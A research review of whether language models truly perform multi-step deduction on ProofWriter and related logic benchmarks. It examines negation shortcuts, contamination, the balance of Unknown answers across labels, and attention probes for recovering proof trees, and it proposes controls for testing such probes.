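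The Iterative model scored 97.1% on Electricity4, far above the All-At-Once model. It hadn't seen rules with three conditions in training either, so the unusual form of one Electricity4 rule is probably not the main reason other models fail on that test set. Its success fits the explanation that those models accept a rule's conclusion without checking its conditions far enough back. A model that derives one step at a time can't conclude that the bell rings until it has derived that a current runs through the bell.

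Its short proofs are less accurate than the All-At-Once model's. At depth 1 in the closed-world version, 95.4% of its proofs were correct, compared with 99.7% for All-At-Once. Negation as failure may be part of the reason. If the model assumes too early that Erin is not kind, it adds a wrong conclusion to the theory, and nothing removes it later. In the open-world version, where the model never has to make such assumptions, 97.8% of its proofs were correct.

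Training on single steps doesn't remove clues in the wording either. The model in *FaiRR* that wrote "Dave is quiet" about an unfamiliar person worked step by step. Enström and colleagues' model occasionally replaced "fearless" with "courageous", which produced a rule that isn't in the puzzle. It also occasionally stopped and answered True because it had proved a synonym of the predicate in question, which is the wrong statement.

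### Learning from steps without writing them

Exhaustive derivation is slow, so a model that could learn from proof steps and then answer directly would be useful. Vompa and Tammet trained their networks on sequences that contain a SimpleLogic puzzle, its answer and a written proof. The network has access to the puzzle when it produces the answer or the proof, but it has no access to the proof when it produces the answer. Any improvement in the direct answers must therefore come from what the network learned.

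Training on steps raised the accuracy of direct answers on LP by an average of 18.9 points up to depth 6, with a margin of error of 8.4. This was the largest effect of any measure tested, and more than twice that of the edited puzzles. The training used no symbolic program and the same number of puzzles. The networks did have some help with reading, because every input word was tagged as part of a fact, a condition or a conclusion.

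The benefit also depends on the number of layers in the network. A network needs at least as many layers as the proof has steps, and in practice far more to match the accuracy of written proofs. With 128 layers instead of eight, direct answers on LP became about as accurate as written step-by-step proofs up to depth 6, the greatest depth in training, but training took about two weeks instead of 12 hours. On deeper questions, the networks still did better when they wrote out the steps.

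## What the shortcuts mean for testing current language models and reading their internals

Researchers now usually test large language models on ProofWriter by prompting them, without training them on the dataset. A prompted model hasn't learned the generator's correlations unless its pretraining data included the public files. But it may have tendencies learned from other data that happen to fit the labels.

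### "Not" as a clue for models trained on other data

Juran and colleagues measured how well such a habit would do on ProofWriter's True and False questions, leaving out Unknown. About 96% of the False questions contain a negation, compared with 7% of the True ones, so answering False exactly when the question is negated scores 94.5%. This is above the 90% estimated earlier from the recipe.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 3,000 logic problems that did not come from ProofWriter. One training set came from a generator that builds a proof and adds distractors. The other mixed several types of problem, chosen partly by how many steps every proof must contain. The table shows the percentage of ProofWriter's True and False questions that each model got right when those were the only two answers allowed.

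| Model | Standard generator | Mixed problem types |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 94 | 86 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86 | 85 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89 | 77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87 | 83 |

None of these models does better than the negation rule. The standard generator seems to give better training data for models of every size, but the rule gives the right answer on 378 of the 400 test questions. On the other 22, training on the mixed set gives higher scores, by 17 points for the smallest model and 10 points for the largest. Twenty-two questions are too few for a precise comparison, but they are the only ones a model would get wrong by following the rule.

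The smallest model's habit probably comes from pretraining, like RoBERTa's tendency to treat statements with "not" as contradictions. It didn't come from an imbalance in the fine-tuning data. When Juran and colleagues rebuilt the standard training set so that half the examples of each label were negated, the model's ProofWriter score hardly changed (93.0% instead of 93.5%). If the habit does come from pretraining, prompting a model instead of training it doesn't remove the problem.

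### What the usual test set can show

*Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (2025) uses a common setup of 600 questions from the depth-5 part of the open-world data, with true, false and unknown as the possible answers. It compares ordinary prompts, prompts that elicit written reasoning, and prompts whose worked examples contain symbolic notation.

Unknown questions have no proof depth, so the depth label doesn't apply to them. A shortcut's score depends on the mix of labels. Suppose the three labels are equally common, and half of the Unknown questions concern facts that no rule concludes, as the recipe intends. A model that followed only the negation rule would then score about 63%, and one that also used conclusion matching to pick out Unknown questions would score about 80%. Both figures are estimates, but an accuracy below 80% on such a test set is weak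 evidence of five-step deduction.

A score well above 80% is harder to explain by shortcuts, and it would not be surprising from the strongest current models. Juran and colleagues tested three models on their own problems, in which no planned step can be skipped. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got all the True and False problems right, including those with 13 or more steps, and Gemma-4-31B got 95% of the longest ones right. With low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b fell from 89% on problems with one to three steps to 10% on the longest. So some current models can chain many more than five steps, at least when they write out their reasoning.

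No one seems to have published results for a leading 2026 model on ProofWriter or RuleTaker that break down accuracy by both label and depth and compare it with a shortcut baseline.

### Contamination

ProofWriter's questions, answers and proofs have been public for years. A model pretrained on them might have memorised individual answers or learned the same correlations as a model fine-tuned on the dataset.

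Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) developed a test for memorisation that does not need access to the pretraining data. If the order of a benchmark's examples is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the file should assign every order the same probability. If a model assigns the published order a clearly higher probability than shuffled orders, that is evidence that the file was in its training data. For ProofWriter, testers would have to shuffle whole theories, because the questions about one theory belong together. Nobody seems to have published results from this test on ProofWriter.

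Testers can also use the same generator to make new theories. If a model does worse on these than on the published ones, it has probably memorised some answers. If it does equally well, it may still be using shortcuts that work on both sets.

### Which errors to look for

In the open-world data, a model can get Unknown questions wrong by treating the theory as closed-world or, conversely, by treating the question as provable. In the theory from the first section, Anne is big, big people are rough, rough people are green, and anyone young and rough is kind. The correct answer to both questions below is Unknown.

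| Question | Answer from a closed-world reading | Answer from presuming a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Anne is kind | False | True |
| Anne is not kind | True | False |

The number of Unknown questions that a model labels False mixes the two habits. Testers can separate them only by splitting the errors by polarity.

The closed-world reading is an easy mistake. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that infers Alex lacks access because Alex isn't a manager, although Alex has access as an engineer. Training can also encourage this mistake. Juran and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on a mixture that included problems listing every fact about a small world, then tested it on FOLIO, a collection of more natural logic problems. The model labeled 38% of the undecided FOLIO statements as contradictions. That share fell to 26% when the training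 problems omitted some facts, which left some of their answers undecided too.

The same study found signs that models assume a proof exists. Each group of three related problems had one with a provable statement, one missing a premise that every proof needs, and one with the statement negated. The models often still treated the statement as proved without the premise, and none solved all three problems in more than about a third of the groups. These were small fine-tuned models and the problems did not come from ProofWriter, but the error resembles RoBERTa's failures after single deletions in RuleTaker.

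Larger models often make the opposite error, answering Unknown when a proof exists. Chen and colleagues report accuracy by label for JustLogic, where Unknown is called Uncertain and is the correct answer to 34.9% of the questions. All figures are percentages.

| Model | True questions | False questions | Uncertain questions | Share answered Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9 | 83.2 | 95.6 | 43.0 |
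| DeepSeek R1 | 78.6 | 69.3 | 95.5 | 43.4 |
| OpenAI o1 | 63.0 | 63.6 | 95.2 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 56.7 | 45.1 | 92.9 | 55.3 |

GPT-4o answers "Uncertain" to more than half of all the questions, so its score of 92.9% on the Uncertain questions doesn't mean that it ruled out every proof. The clues to JustLogic's Uncertain questions described earlier may raise these scores further.

False questions seem to be particularly hard for models. *QMFOL* (2026), another generated benchmark, reports that most of the models it tested exceed 98% accuracy on True questions, but that even GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort labels 5.7% of False questions Unknown. It attributes this partly to the models' tendency to reason forwards from the premises.

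The pattern may be different on ProofWriter. *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* reports that one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model recognised False questions most reliably and Unknown questions least reliably. That result would fit either habit in the first table of this subsection, and only splitting the results by polarity could distinguish them.

The wording of the prompt can also affect how often a model answers Unknown. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tests this by replacing "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or labelling the three options A, B and C. The facts and the question stay the same, so the logic can't explain any change in a model's answers.

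### Checking the written proof

A tester can ask for a proof even when a model guesses its answer from the word "not". Zhang, Mao and colleagues use a solver to check each step a model writes. The solver combines the sentences cited for a step with the negation of its conclusion. If they can't all be true together, the conclusion follows and later steps may use it. The method also traces which steps the final answer depends on, so a valid but irrelevant step earns no credit for a correct answer. The researchers trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters this way on ProverQA, a different dataset, which improved the models' answers on three benchmarks, including ProofWriter.

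Juran and colleagues use a looser check, testing only whether the sentences cited in a proof are enough to establish the answer. They trained Qwen3-0.6B to write proofs, using several datasets other than ProofWriter. On ProofWriter's True and False questions, only 10–17% of its responses had the right answer and sufficient citations. The same model scored 86–94% in the earlier table when it only had to choose a label. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, since writing a proof also lowers the accuracy of the answers, but the gap is far too large for label accuracy to measure whether such a model can find a proof.

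### Recovering a proof from attention

Researchers can look for traces of a proof inside a model instead of judging it by what it writes. They often use a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the puzzle from the model's internal values. *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a probe to recover ProofWriter proofs from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

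Hou and colleagues' probe receives attention weights, which control how much information one position in the text takes from another. LLaMA has millions of these weights for a typical puzzle, so the researchers averaged them over the parallel attention heads in each layer and pooled those between the words of the question and the words of each statement. They also dropped the layers whose attention LLaMA did not need. This left one number per statement for each of 19 layers, or 14 in a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on the task.

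The probe first predicts whether a statement belongs to the proof and, if it does, then predicts its height in the proof tree. It uses the k-nearest-neighbours method, which gives a new case the most common label among the known cases closest to it. Hou and colleagues chose such a simple method so that the probe wouldn't learn to solve the puzzles itself.

As a control, they ran the same probe on a LLaMA network with random, untrained parameters. If F is the probe's F1 score on the trained model, averaged equally over the classes, and F₀ is its score on the untrained one, the reported probing score is

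(F − F₀) / (1 − F₀).

A score of 0 means the trained model's attention is no more informative than the untrained model's, and 1 means the probe is always right. The table shows the underlying F1 scores, in percent, for proofs with one rule application. "Prompted" means LLaMA was given four worked examples but was not trained on the task.

| Statements in the theory | In the proof? Untrained | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Height? Untrained | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
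|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62.4 | 79.2 | 80.5 | 47.4 | 96.5 | 98.0 |
| 8 | 63.3 | 73.4 | 78.0 | 54.7 | 92.6 | 98.4 |
| 16 | 49.8 | 58.4 | 60.4 | 44.4 | 87.7 | 94.1 |
| 24 | 48.4 | 53.3 | 57.3 | 51.8 | 90.5 | 97.3 |

Hou and colleagues conclude that the probe detects the proof tree for most examples and that LLaMA uses multi-step reasoning in many cases. They also found that predictions of which statements belong to the proof stop improving after the second layer, while predictions of height keep improving up to the middle layers. They think this indicates that the model first selects the relevant statements and then works out the step.

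### What else the probe could be reading

The probe's high scores for height don't show that the model applies rules. Hou and colleagues used only questions of depth 0 and 1, partly because longer proofs can be put together in more than one way. A one-step proof consists of one or more facts at height 0 and a rule at height 1, so the probe only has to tell a fact from a rule to predict the height. Rules are longer and usually contain words such as "if" or "all", so the probe could score highly on any model that processes facts and rules differently. When the theory has just two statements, the probe gets every height right even from the untrained network.

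Selecting the statements that belong to the proof is the harder task, and the probe's scores on it are low for theories of ordinary size. With 24 statements, always predicting "not in the proof" would score about 48%, and the probe scores only 53.3% using the prompted model's attention. It scores 57.3% on the fine-tuned LLaMA, even though that model answers every question correctly. Either the model finds its answers without concentrating its attention on the proof, or the averaging has removed the evidence.

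Matching words could also produce some of the signal. At depth 0, the relevant statement is the question itself, apart from a possible "not". At depth 1, the relevant fact usually shares a name with the question, and the relevant rule shares a property. A model that attends to repeated words in its second layer would look as if it were selecting the proof. The untrained control can't rule this out, because it shows what the probe can extract from an untrained model, and a model learns to match words during training.

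The choice of questions is also a problem, because the data seem to include only provable ones. This makes sense, since an unprovable statement has no proof tree to recover. It also fits the number of questions. ProofWriter's open-world test sets should contain about 12,000 theories, each with two questions about stated facts, for a total of about 24,000. Hou and colleagues have 24,270 test questions at depth 0. LLaMA could therefore have answered most of the questions by checking for "not". Its accuracy with two worked examples is almost the same at every depth, from 75.6% at depth 0 to 73.7% at depth 3, as one would expect if it were using a clue that doesn't depend on proof length.

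They also report that LLaMA is more accurate on batches of questions where the probe predicts height well, with a correlation of 0.71. The number of statements could explain at least part of this correlation. As the number of statements rises from 4 to 24, LLaMA's accuracy falls from 95.1% to 86.1%, and the probing score for height falls from 93.3 to 80.3.

A probe for provability or depth could also rely on shortcuts. A provability probe may be detecting whether some rule has a conclusion that matches the question. A depth probe whose data combine D0 to D5 may be detecting the length of the theory or the number of rules, both of which the depth filter affects.

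### Four checks on the Anne theory

A probe might decode from a model's internal values that "Anne is green" is provable, or that the model has derived the intermediate conclusion "Anne is rough". Four checks would help show whether the model really carried out the deduction.

A probe needs a surface baseline, which is the same kind of classifier trained on features that need no deduction, such as the number of rules, the words shared with the question, and whether a rule's conclusion matches it. In the Anne theory, matching conclusions can't separate "green" from "kind", but the number of conditions in the rule can, so the baseline has to include that feature too. Only the probe's accuracy above the baseline is of interest.

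Deleting "Anne is big", which the proof needs, should make the probe stop predicting that the question is provable, while deleting the rule about kindness should make no difference. A stricter test adds "Bob is quiet" to the theory and then swaps the two names, so that Bob is big and Anne is quiet. The swap keeps the words and the length the same, so a probe that has learned to count words or rules will make the same prediction before and after it.

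Researchers can train the probe on theories from one generator and test it on theories from another that uses the same language. For example, the second generator could ensure that rules with two conditions apply as often as rules with one. It could still produce the Anne theory, but the number of conditions would no longer help predict whether a rule applies. Researchers should also check the model's own answers on the new theories. If both the probe's accuracy and the model's answers get worse, the model may have stopped deducing, and the probe's results may correctly reflect that.

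The first three checks test what information is present, but a model may contain information it never uses. An intervention can test whether it uses "Anne is rough". The tester runs the model on the two versions of the theory with the names exchanged, then copies the values the probe reads from the run where Anne is quiet into the run where she is big. If the model relies on those values, its answer to "Anne is green" should change from True to Unknown, while its answer to "Anne is big" should stay True. Copying random values of similar size should not have this selective effect.

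Hou and colleagues did not run any of these checks on ProofWriter. They used the untrained network instead of a surface baseline. They rewrote a sentence that the proof did not need as "That ... is false", but did not alter the needed ones. After this change, LLaMA's accuracy fell by around 10 points where the probe had predicted height poorly and rose by around 4 points where the probe had predicted it well. They did not test the probe on theories from a different generator.

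They did intervene, but on another model and another task. GPT-2 had to find the k-th smallest number in a list, and removing the 10% of attention heads most sensitive to the size of the numbers greatly reduced its accuracy. Removing 40% of the heads most sensitive to position had little effect. This is good evidence about how GPT-2 handles lists of numbers, but it doesn't show that LLaMA uses the patterns found on ProofWriter.

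*A Implies B* (2024) uses interventions to find the circuits, or groups of components, that Gemma-2 and Mistral-7B use to solve propositional logic puzzles made for the study. The models have to write a short proof for each puzzle. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B struggled with "and", so the analysis of those two models covers only the version with "or", on which about 83% and 70% of their proofs were correct, respectively. Purpose-built puzzles make it easier to construct pairs that differ in only one respect, but the results don't show how a model answers ProofWriter questions.

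The other studies of deletions and different samplers discussed above looked at models' answers rather than their internal values. No published study seems to have run any of the four checks on a probe for RuleTaker or ProofWriter. The surface baseline would be the easiest to start with, since Hou and colleagues have released their code and the baseline needs only the text of the puzzles.
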